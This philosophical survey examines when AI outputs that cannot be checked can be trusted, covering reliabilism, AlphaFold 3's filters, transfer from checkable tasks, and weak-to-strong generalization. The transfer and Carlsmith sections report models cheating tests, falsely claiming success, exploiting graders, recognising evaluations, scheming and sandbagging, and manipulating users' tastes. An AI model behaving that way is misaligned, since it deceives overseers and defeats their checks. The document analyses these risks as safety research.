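Another critic, Alvarado (2024), thinks opacity causes more trouble than the theory's supporters admit (*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*). As Rathkopf (2026) summarizes the argument in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, anyone who wants to use a model for rigorous work must know how and why it fails. This is generally impossible with a deep neural network, because people can't trace an error to a particular step. Supporters of computational reliabilism must therefore either find out what happens inside the network or accept that their indicators aren't good enough for rigorous science.

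The strength of this objection depends on whether the output will be tested before anyone relies on it. Suppose a company will run a clinical trial of every drug a model suggests before doctors can prescribe it. Knowing why the model suggests bad drugs could save the company money, but if a trial decisively showed that a drug worked, that knowledge wouldn't make the result more convincing. A doctor who has to act on a model's untested diagnosis, however, needs to know whether the model tends to be wrong about patients like this one, and its record gives only its average error rate.

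Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think it neglects the people who use the systems. One of their examples is a rescue robot that labels objects in its camera images. When the screen shows "door, 100%", a new operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limitations will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the machine and its user need to be assessed together.

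Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes. The robot can map radiation levels for a police officer investigating a possible bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead the officer if the contamination has another source. Because such a mistake could be extremely dangerous, they would require a much higher success rate than for a less critical system before calling the process reliable.

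This relies on *pragmatic encroachment*, the controversial view that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake. The practical advice doesn't require that view. The probability that the map is correct is the same whether one life or a hundred depends on it, but people should demand a higher probability before risking a hundred lives than before risking one.

Few police officers could judge the robot's reliability for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess both the machine and the training of its users. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt thereby concede part of Alvarado's point, since the certifiers need to know something about the inside of the system to see where errors might come from.

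An officer who has opened the door no longer needs the certificate to know that it is a door. The radiation map is harder to check in person, because entering the room could expose the officer to the radiation the map is supposed to show.

### AlphaFold 3 and its filters

To escape Alvarado's dilemma, Rathkopf proposes that scientists ask whether the whole workflow is reliable, rather than whether the model is. The workflow includes the steps that filter the model's outputs and show users how far to trust them, so it can be more reliable than the model.

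His main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the 3D structures of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most parts of the chain fold into a particular shape. AlphaFold 3 starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a structure is left, so it can produce many candidate structures for the same protein.

Some stretches of a protein, called *disordered regions*, never settle into one shape. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a neat, compact structure for them anyway. Rathkopf calls such an error a *hallucination*. He means that the output misrepresents its subject, that nobody intended the distortion as a useful simplification, and that the error arose when the model generated the output rather than from mistakes in the data.

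He thinks better training will never eliminate these errors. There are about $10^{130}$ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and no realistic collection of examples could determine the right structure for all of them. DeepMind reduced the problem by supplementing the training data with predictions from an older model, which drew disordered regions as loose loops. But some hallucinations remained, and the workflow deals with them in two ways.

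One is *candidate ranking*, which gives users the candidate with the best score. A separate part of the network, the *confidence head*, is trained to predict how far each candidate differs from experimentally determined structures. The score combines this prediction with rules based on chemistry. A candidate loses points if atoms from different chains overlap too much, and gains points if more of the protein is exposed to its surroundings, as disordered regions usually are.

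The other is a score called *pLDDT*, which also comes from the confidence head and estimates how accurate the structure is around each atom. A biologist can use it to rely on one part of a structure while ignoring another.

These are output checks, because they apply to a particular structure. As with other imperfect checks, what people knew beforehand still matters. Suppose 80 percent of the regions in a typical prediction are accurate, and 90 percent of accurate regions and 10 percent of inaccurate ones get a high pLDDT score. A region with a high score is then 97 percent likely to be accurate. If a biologist has reason to think a protein is mostly disordered, so that only 30 percent of the predicted regions are likely to be accurate, a region with the same high score is only 79 percent likely to be accurate.

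The same network produces both the structures and the confidence scores, so both might reflect the same mistakes. Rathkopf replies that the confidence head is trained on a different task, so it can detect errors that the structure-generating part keeps making. He also reports that DeepMind tested both filters on data it hadn't used to train that part. The more candidates the model produced, the more accurate the highest-ranked one was, and low pLDDT scores tended to mark disordered regions. This is process evidence about the filters, and a biologist who lacks an experimental structure relies on these tests, usually without having seen them.

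Rathkopf also explains why the filters have to use knowledge about proteins. Other researchers had defined a hallucination as an output that would be very unlikely in the real data. In experiments with artificial data, they removed 95 percent of hallucinations by discarding outputs whose details kept changing while the model generated them. Rathkopf objects that in science an unusual output could be a mistake or a discovery, so a filter that rejects unusual outputs would discard both.

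### Weather forecasts that include impossible weather

Rathkopf's second example is SEEDS, a system for weather forecasting. Small differences in today's weather can lead to very different weather two weeks later, so forecasters run many simulations with slightly different starting points. They call the results an *ensemble*. Each conventional simulation takes a lot of computing power. SEEDS starts with a few of them and uses a model similar to the one in AlphaFold 3 to generate many more weather maps, typically 512 in all, with much less computing power.

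Each map is supposed to show weather that could happen, but some may not. Warm air is lighter than cold air, so the temperature of a layer of air limits how quickly pressure can fall with height. A generated map might show a plausible temperature and a plausible pressure that could never occur together. Rathkopf reports that the developers of SEEDS ran some checks for such errors but could not rule them out in individual maps.

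He argues that SEEDS can still support reliable forecasts, because each map is only a tiny part of the ensemble. A few impossible maps do little harm as long as their errors aren't all in the same direction.

How much a few impossible maps distort a forecast depends on what is being forecast. Suppose that 5 percent of the maps in an ensemble are impossible and that all of those show rain. If 30 percent of the other maps show rain, the share in the whole ensemble rises to 33.5 percent, which few people would notice. But if all the impossible maps show a cyclone and only 1 percent of the others do, the share rises to about 6 percent, six times what it should be. Forecasters want large ensembles partly to estimate the chances of rare events like cyclones, and hallucinations could do the most damage to those estimates.

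Even without impossible maps, forecasters can't assume a 30 percent chance of rain just because 30 percent of the maps show it. The maps reflect the modellers' choices and are not a random sample of possible futures. The developers therefore corrected the results for bias and compared the probabilities with weather records they had held back. Rathkopf adds that success on past weather is a good guide only if future conditions will be similar in the ways that affect the forecasts, and judging this takes knowledge of meteorology.

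Rathkopf considers the objection that none of this is necessary because anyone can wait two weeks and see what the weather does. But people have to act before then, as with the flood forecast.

### What is still in dispute

Rathkopf replies to Duede that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists judge whether a method is reliable enough to guide their research long before they have tested its results. DeepMind's researchers, for example, had theoretical reasons to expect that AlphaFold would predict realistic structures, and Rathkopf says these reasons helped the project get funding.

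This shows that process evidence matters when people decide what to pursue. Duede agrees, since the network's 78 percent accuracy made the connection between knots' invariants worth pursuing. But this doesn't show that the accuracy still matters once there is a proof. Duede also explicitly allows for outputs that scientists treat as findings, although Rathkopf describes Duede as treating AI as basically a tool for discovery. One of Duede's examples of such outputs is protein structures, which are also Rathkopf's main example.

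Duede and Durán disagree less than it seems about results that someone has confirmed by other means. Duede says that independent verification makes a network's opacity irrelevant, and Durán accepts that a successful trial can justify a suggestion from a system with no medical knowledge. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) treat the past success of people working with AI as a reliability indicator. But they point out that if people had the true answer when they had to decide, even the AI's prediction would be redundant.

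The disagreement is over outputs that people use without such a check. In his paper on discovery, Duede says that for now only transparency could fully justify them. Durán thinks evidence from outside the system can be enough, and Rathkopf thinks a good workflow can be. AlphaFold 3 supports Rathkopf's view. Biologists can't trace its errors through the network, but they know that it tends to go wrong in disordered regions, and they have a tested score that helps identify these errors. For errors of this kind, knowing where the model fails may be enough, even if nobody knows why it fails.

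Alvarado's objection still applies to kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. People design filters for the mistakes they know about and test them on the cases they have. If the model makes an unfamiliar kind of mistake on unusual proteins, the result could still get a high confidence score and pass through the ranking. Duede's warning about rare cases applies to the workflow as much as to the model.

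Rathkopf also concedes that a workflow like AlphaFold 3's or SEEDS's requires mature knowledge of the subject. Biologists already knew a great deal about how proteins fold and what disordered regions look like, and meteorologists knew the physics of the atmosphere and how to interpret ensembles. Without such knowledge, Rathkopf says, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a model that hallucinates.

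The knot theorem shows that a direct check can succeed where a filter of this kind would have been hard to build. When the network made its predictions, mathematicians didn't know how the two kinds of invariant were related, so they had little except examples to judge a proposed formula by. They could still recognize a valid proof.

In experimental science, it may be harder to keep the test of an idea separate from the system that proposed it. Suppose an AI model suggests a drug and also writes the software that analyses the trial. The same wrong assumption about which patients count as recovered could make a useless drug look promising at both stages. The trial would then be weaker evidence than it seemed, and the researchers would need to know how the model reached its result or have someone else analyse the data.

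## From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Asking someone else to analyse the trial is a good safeguard as long as somebody can do it. But with *tasks beyond checking*, nobody can test the outputs directly before having to rely on them. The system's record on other work may then be most of the evidence available, and how good that evidence is depends partly on why the outputs can't be checked.

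Sometimes nobody can judge the output. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and people who can't reliably tell whether it is safe to run. Other outputs may be short but call for judgements that people tend to get wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks* for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. (It is also hard to give exact criteria for whether a picture contains a bus, but people rarely get that wrong.) A historical example of flawed judgement is the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists that a substance called the ether carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in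 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

Other outputs can be checked, but the check takes too much work, like the lawyer's search for cases that a draft left out, or comes too late, as with Thursday's flood. Finally, a wrong output may do irreversible harm before anyone finds the mistake. For example, an operator can't safely give an AI model control of an electricity grid to find out whether it would abuse that control.

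A firm that can't check every draft can check a random sample. A town that has to act before it knows whether a flood forecast is right can look at how the model did on last year's floods. Both records cover the same kind of task as the new output. There can be no such record for tasks that nobody can judge, or for tasks where a single mistake would be a disaster. Anyone who trusts a model with these tasks has to infer its reliability from its success at other kinds of task.

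### The transfer argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The generator is reliable on tasks that people can check.
2. The same process produces its outputs on tasks beyond checking.
3. No difference between the two sets of tasks affects how reliable the process is.
4. So the generator is also reliable on tasks beyond checking.

The first premise is the easiest to support, but a record of passed checks overstates a generator's reliability if the checks miss many wrong outputs.

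No amount of evidence for the first premise can make up for doubt about the third. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of checkable tasks right. It might also get 95 percent of uncheckable tasks right, or it might get only 40 percent right. Both hypotheses predict the same results on checkable tasks, so those results can't show which is true. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should expect 67.5 percent accuracy on uncheckable tasks, even after another million successes on checkable ones. The same limit applied to the vehicle with 1,000 clean scenarios from its old setting.

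Success at many *different* kinds of task is more useful evidence. If a model does equally well at law, chemistry and programming, then at least some large differences between tasks don't affect its performance, which makes it a little more plausible that the next difference won't either.

### Is it really the same process?

Goldman's difficulty about how broadly to describe a process, which philosophers call the *generality problem*, matters more for the second premise than it did for estimating $p$, even though the premise may look safe because the same trained model produces all the outputs.

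Changing how we describe the process only moves the problem between the second and third premises. If the process is "Claude answering questions", it covers both the tasks people can check and the tasks they can't, so the second premise is true. But the third becomes doubtful, because Claude may answer some kinds of question much better than others. If the process is "Claude answering the kinds of question that its developers could mark", its reliability probably varies less, but it doesn't produce the outputs people can't check, so the second premise is false.

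Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model for which the narrow description is correct. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 375 multiple-choice questions, each of which appeared under two labels, A and B. They trained the model to imitate Alice, who answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob, who does the opposite. After training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

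They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions with label A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, about what the original Gemma had scored. Its accuracy on the same kind of question with label B fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Somebody who checked only the A questions would have seen steady improvement.

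Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. They treat the AI model as a mixture of *policies*, or ways of responding, where policy $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the responses. An adjustable score $\eta_i$ determines each share, and a higher score means a larger share. If training adjusts the scores to increase the average reward, each score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}),$$

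where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the whole mixture. In the long run, only the policies with the highest reward on the training tasks keep any share. How a policy behaves on other tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so training neither favours nor removes a policy that behaves badly there.

They designed this model to fail and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Refusals are also easy to notice. But the same thing happened in a version where, instead of refusing, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, which looks like any other answer.

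In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. Bowkis and colleagues mention a common remedy, continuing to train a model on its current work, as one reason to worry less about the model losing its skill between training and use. That remedy wouldn't help if the model were always about to meet a kind of task on which it behaves differently, as it did here with the 2026 and then the 2027 tasks.

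### What separates the two sets of tasks

Developers can reward a model for being correct only on tasks where somebody can tell what is correct. On other tasks, they can reward it only for what judges approve of. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the judges are systematically wrong, training will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Some people expect that training models on an increasingly wide range of checkable tasks will also make them good at tasks people cannot check, and current models write well even though nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train models for it directly. A model's good writing therefore does not show that its skills carry over to tasks nobody can judge.

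Tasks that people can't check are also often harder, and models may behave differently when they can't do what they were asked. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 experiments with impossible programming tasks. By default, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent. The models' record on tasks they could solve would reveal little of this behavior. A user with a good check would discover a false claim of success, but a user who couldn't check the task might have only the model's claim to rely on.

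Another difference is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. Barzdukas and colleagues also mention work in which models reasoned about how a grader would probably score them.

Suppose a model behaves well 99 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, it will behave well in 90.2 percent of them overall, close to its rate in ordinary use. If it recognises 20.6 percent, it will behave well in 91.9 percent. The model seems to have improved, but its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

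This is a particular problem for the transfer argument, because the two sets of tasks differ in whether anyone can check the result. A capable model may be able to tell from small clues that a question has a known answer, just as a restaurant's staff may be able to tell that a customer is an inspector. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI model that writes a test for another model and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

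### Testing a detector on a known signal

Physicists face a similar problem when they build an instrument to look for something that nobody has reliably detected. In the 1980s, the sociologist Harry Collins described it in a study of the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that moving masses produce. To test a detector, physicists need to see whether it gives the correct result. But they don't know whether the correct result is "waves" or "no waves" until they have a good detector. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) summarizes his view that the reasons scientists gave for doubting Weber were not really about the evidence. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* describes his conclusion that an agreement from outside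 the experimental procedures breaks the circle.

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists have a reasonable solution, *calibration*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains, they first test the instrument on something they already understand. For example, before trusting a new type of spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, they can check whether it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen.

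Calibration is useful only if the known signal resembles the unknown one in the ways that affect the instrument, and physicists disputed whether it did in Weber's case. Other physicists fed artificial pulses into their detectors and found that Weber's method of analysing the data detected them less well than their own did. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Weber suggested that real gravitational wave pulses were longer than expected, and that his method was better at finding long ones. If he was right, short artificial pulses did not fairly test his method.

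Franklin thinks the case is unusual. In most experiments, he says, the artificial signal is clearly an adequate substitute for the real one, and when there is doubt, physicists work hard to show that it is.

Tasks with known answers serve the same purpose in AI testing as the artificial pulses did, and the third premise is that they are adequate substitutes for tasks people cannot check. Franklin's reply shows that an argument of this form can be good, so Collins's circle is no reason to reject every inference from known cases to unknown ones. But physicists know from theory how a spectrometer responds to light, and light from hydrogen affects it in the same way as light from anything else. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model responds to a new kind of task. An AI model may also recognise a test and work more carefully during it, which a spectrometer cannot do.

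### Learning from a weaker teacher

Without such a theory, researchers can look for cases where reliability did or didn't carry over. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than they are, so they used a small model in place of the people.

First they trained a small model, the teacher, on a task with known answers. The teacher then answered new questions, sometimes wrongly, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those answers as if they were correct. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the true answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap between teacher and perfect supervision that the student closed:

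$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true answers} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the large model trained on true answers 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied the teacher, including its mistakes, would recover none.

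The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student typically recovered about 25 percent, but nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's.

Students recovered much less on other tasks. They recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers. They usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task that matters more for supervising AI. The confidence method also worsened results on some language tasks.

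These results partly support the transfer argument by showing that a model can become more reliable than the supervision it received. But nobody could have predicted from the language questions how little of the gap students would recover when predicting people's preferences. Calculating that recovery also requires the true answers, which are missing for tasks people cannot check.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their student models may have faced an easier problem than future models will. Humans can do all these tasks, and the students were trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may already have learned most of what they needed. A future model may have to do things that no human has shown it how to do. It may also imitate human mistakes more easily than the students imitated the teacher's, because it will have been trained on so many examples of how people think.

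*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well a student can do, and concludes that the teacher must generalize well and have a good sense of when it is likely to be wrong. These requirements are demanding for human judges, particularly on tasks where their judgement is systematically flawed.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had AI work on the problem. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing methods, at a cost of about $18,000. The best of these methods recovered 97 percent.

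The methods' success did not always carry over to other tasks and models. The best one also worked for judging mathematics and computer code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's answers before training, which were much worse for code. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

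The copies of Claude could also submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, and they found ways to exploit this. On the mathematics task, they discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem of weak supervision. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods using only the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and code for testing whether the methods carried over. This kind of test would not be possible on tasks that people cannot check, because there would be no known answers to hold back.

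### From easy problems to hard ones

The students in these experiments had poor answers to every question, whereas a user more often has good answers to easy questions and none to hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that earlier work disagreed about how well training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones. In 2024 Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that a model trained to solve easy problems may not manage hard ones, but that a model trained to judge answers to easy problems can learn to judge answers to harder ones.

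Kordi and colleagues thought that some of the disagreement came from letting people decide which problems were hard. They used the results of thousands of language models instead. In their formula, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $\beta$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The chance rises to 88 percent if the model's ability is 2 units higher and falls to 12 percent if it is 2 units lower. The researchers chose the values of ability ($\theta$) and difficulty ($\beta$) that best fitted the results. They then divided each of six collections of problems into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

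Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On one collection of college-level questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on groups of similar difficulty but much worse on the harder half. Training on groups of very different difficulty sometimes left a model worse than no extra training. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned by imitating correct answers rather than from rewards, so larger models trained in other ways may do better.

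The study measured how far the benefits of training carry over, which is slightly different from whether a good record on easy problems predicts success on hard ones. In principle, the formula could also be used to make that prediction. A model that solves 88 percent of problems at one difficulty should solve about half of those that are 2 units harder. But the researchers worked out each problem's difficulty by counting how many models got it right, which required knowing the correct answers.

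People can't simply judge for themselves how hard a problem will be for a model. In most of the collections, problems that people would consider hard, such as those from a higher school grade, were barely harder for the models. The strongest link was in a collection of mathematics problems, where problems with longer answers tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.56). In several other collections, problems with longer answers tended to be slightly easier.

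*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a training method that depends on ability carrying over from easy problems to harder ones. A model first learns from a small set of easy problems with known answers, then answers harder problems and learns from a selection of its own answers. If its ability hasn't carried over, it will be learning from its own mistakes.

### Carlsmith on judging outputs and judging processes

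Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), considers what may be the most important use of the transfer argument. *Alignment research* is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith hopes AI models can do much of this work, because people may be too slow and too few, but people would need a way to tell whether the models' research was good.

Carlsmith's distinction between *output-focused* and *process-focused* evaluation is close to the one between output checks and process evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow its claims, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith thinks most real judgements combine the two. A police investigator believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't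 invent a story like that. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same story would be much weaker evidence. A manager's review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, the review may be enough.

For research that people can't judge well, Carlsmith suggests studying how models behave as tasks get harder. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. If a model trained on level 1 does well on level 2, that is some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would do well on level 3.

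This is more informative than a long record at a single level, because it tests whether a step up in difficulty matters. But Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits of training on easier problems tend to fade as the gap in difficulty grows, and that what people call level 3 may be far more than one step up for the model.

Carlsmith says the inference fails completely if the model is *scheming*, which roughly means hiding its real aims to gain power. Such a model might do its best at level 2 so that people would trust it at level 3. He therefore thinks it is especially important to detect and prevent scheming, and that inspecting models' internals could help. Even ruling out certain kinds of deception would strengthen the behavioural evidence.

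He is most optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or mathematics, which he thinks they have historically judged well. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy. He would automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that plans like this could fail even if no model is scheming. Research that looks testable contains many judgements that nobody tests, such as which kinds of bad behaviour to look for and what a result implies about a more advanced model. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes in such judgements, but here the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous model already in use.

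They also doubt that success on a testable substitute would show much. Suppose people want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily grade the designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, even excellent predictions of their results are little help in designing better ones.

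People would also face the problem of combining many pieces of research into one verdict. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the papers prove that the model is safe if the theory is right, but provide no evidence if it is wrong. If the theory has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the model has a 50 percent chance of being safe if the theory is wrong, then the model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. An eleventh paper based on the same theory wouldn't change that.

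Some of Carlsmith's readers objected that alignment research lacks an independent measure of success. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that a company can in the end judge research on making AI more capable by its revenue, but has only fallible human judgement to tell whether a model is aligned. Carlsmith restates another critic's worry that models trained to win long-term human approval will do work that looks good until they take over. Developers can't train against a takeover by penalizing it after it happens. Carlsmith grants the critic that if current methods can automate almost no sophisticated work, their replacements may undermine some of the assumptions in analyses like his.

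The two sides agree on some points. Carlsmith also says that a critical flaw in a safety argument may leave no chance to try again, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same research on how skills carry over. The argument from Bowkis and colleagues shows that people could easily misjudge whether a model that is reliable on testable research is also reliable on the rest, without finding out in time. It doesn't show that such a model would be unreliable on the rest.

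Later results don't settle the matter. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that AI models had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic called the results early positive signals but noted that its tests only approximated misbehaviour in real use. It also hadn't tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

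### Tasks whose answers somebody else knows

To support the third premise, researchers need tasks that the people supervising a model can't judge, but whose answers somebody else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research completed after the model's training data ends, whose results are known but which the model can't have read.

In an experiment of the first kind, people with no training in chemistry might supervise a model that answers chemistry questions, marking only the answers they feel able to judge. The developers train the model on those marks alone. Chemists then mark 300 answers that the supervisors could judge and 300 that they couldn't. If 285 are right in the first group and 282 in the second, the results support the third premise for this model and these questions. If only 255 are right in the second group, accuracy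 has dropped from 95 to 85 percent. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Such a drop could mean that the model does worse where nobody can supervise it, or only that the questions were harder. To find out which, researchers could repeat the experiment with chemistry students as supervisors. If the model did better on the questions that only the students could judge, supervision was probably the cause. If it did no better, the questions were probably just hard. The transfer argument would fail in either case, but in the second, researchers might still be able to predict the model's accuracy on harder questions by estimating how quickly accuracy falls with difficulty.

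For finished research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving a model the notes, code and other documents from the middle of a project and comparing what it does next with what the human researchers did. They also suggest using older models for some experiments, because more research has finished since their training data ended.

When checking is possible but takes a lot of work, checking a random sample of the finished outputs also avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the sample is chosen only after the model has finished. But the sample can't include tasks that nobody is able to judge.

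The chemistry experiment gets closer to those tasks, though somebody still has to know the answers. Applying its results to questions that no chemist can answer requires assuming that the model will cope with chemists' limits as well as it coped with non-experts' limits. Repeating the experiment with supervisors at several skill levels would make that assumption more plausible, especially if the model stayed as accurate each time.

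According to Bowkis and colleagues, people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than humans. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch because they write out their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. If a more capable model misbehaved without these signs, experiments on earlier models might not have shown how often it does so.

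## Checking the steps when the result cannot be checked

When nobody can test an output, and the generator's record on other tasks is a poor guide, a user may still be able to examine how the generator reached the result. Suppose a city asks an AI model how much a new tram line will have cost by the time it opens in 2040. Nobody can check the total for years, but if the model writes out its calculation, an engineer can check the length of track against the map, and an accountant can look up the price of steel and redo the multiplication.

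A record shows how often a generator goes wrong, whereas the steps may show whether it went wrong this time. Reading them is therefore closer to an output check than to process evidence, and it depends in the same way on how often reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose a result is right exactly when all $n$ of its steps are right, errors are independent, and the reviewer passes every correct step. If every step passes, the probability that the result is right is

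$$\left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\right)^n,$$

where $p$ is now the probability that a single step is correct and $f$ the probability that a wrong step passes. If $p$ is 99 percent and $f$ is 10 percent, a calculation with 20 steps is 82 percent likely to be right before the review and 98 percent after it. With 200 steps, the review raises the probability from 13 to only 82 percent.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI models that check proofs. If a model judges each step correctly with a fixed probability, its accuracy on whole proofs should fall exponentially as the proofs get longer. In one test, which used short proofs, the four best models got only slightly worse as the proofs grew. For all but a couple of the 14 weakest models, accuracy fell almost to zero by 30 to 35 steps.

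Even a perfect review of the steps can miss an omitted step. If the model left out the water pipes that the city will have to move, every line of the tram calculation may be correct and the total still too low.

### The case for supervising steps

In a 2022 post for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging steps. They distinguished two ways to train an AI system. With *outcome supervision*, developers reward the system according to its results. With *process supervision*, people break the task into parts they understand and give feedback on each part.

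Stuhlmüller and Byun's main examples are tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over several decades or choosing a government policy. Developers can easily collect outcomes for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that AI will therefore become very good at short tasks and remain poor at the long-range thinking that society needs more. They want developers to reduce long tasks to short ones that people can demonstrate and judge today.

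For example, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would be good for them could first decide what kind of supplement and what benefit they mean, then search for studies. For each study, they could ask whether the participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomized trial, and whether it had any obvious flaws. A person can check a model's answer to each of these questions without waiting to see what the supplements do.

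People already trust some results they cannot check directly because they can check the steps behind them. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its plan and parts were well understood, although nobody had deployed it before. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

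In both cases, some of the trust comes from earlier outcomes. Engineers understand a telescope's parts partly because they have tested them, and researchers prefer randomized trials because other methods have misled them. Judging steps works well if experience has shown which kinds of step are sound. When a policy has no precedent, a reviewer may confirm every fact in the model's argument and still have little idea whether such arguments lead to good policies.

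The other reason for supervising steps is that a system can exploit a measure of outcomes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, imagine an AI assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction. It could earn more reward by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If the reward instead depends only on what people think of each action, the nudging earns nothing extra, because later changes in users' tastes don't count.

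Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers will feel pressure to abandon process supervision. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained on overall results did much better than systems built from separate, understandable parts, and replaced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that advanced process-based systems would reject changes that made their parts harder to understand. A commenter on the post doubted that the people running such systems would keep this restriction if dropping it improved the results.

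### What approval of each step guarantees

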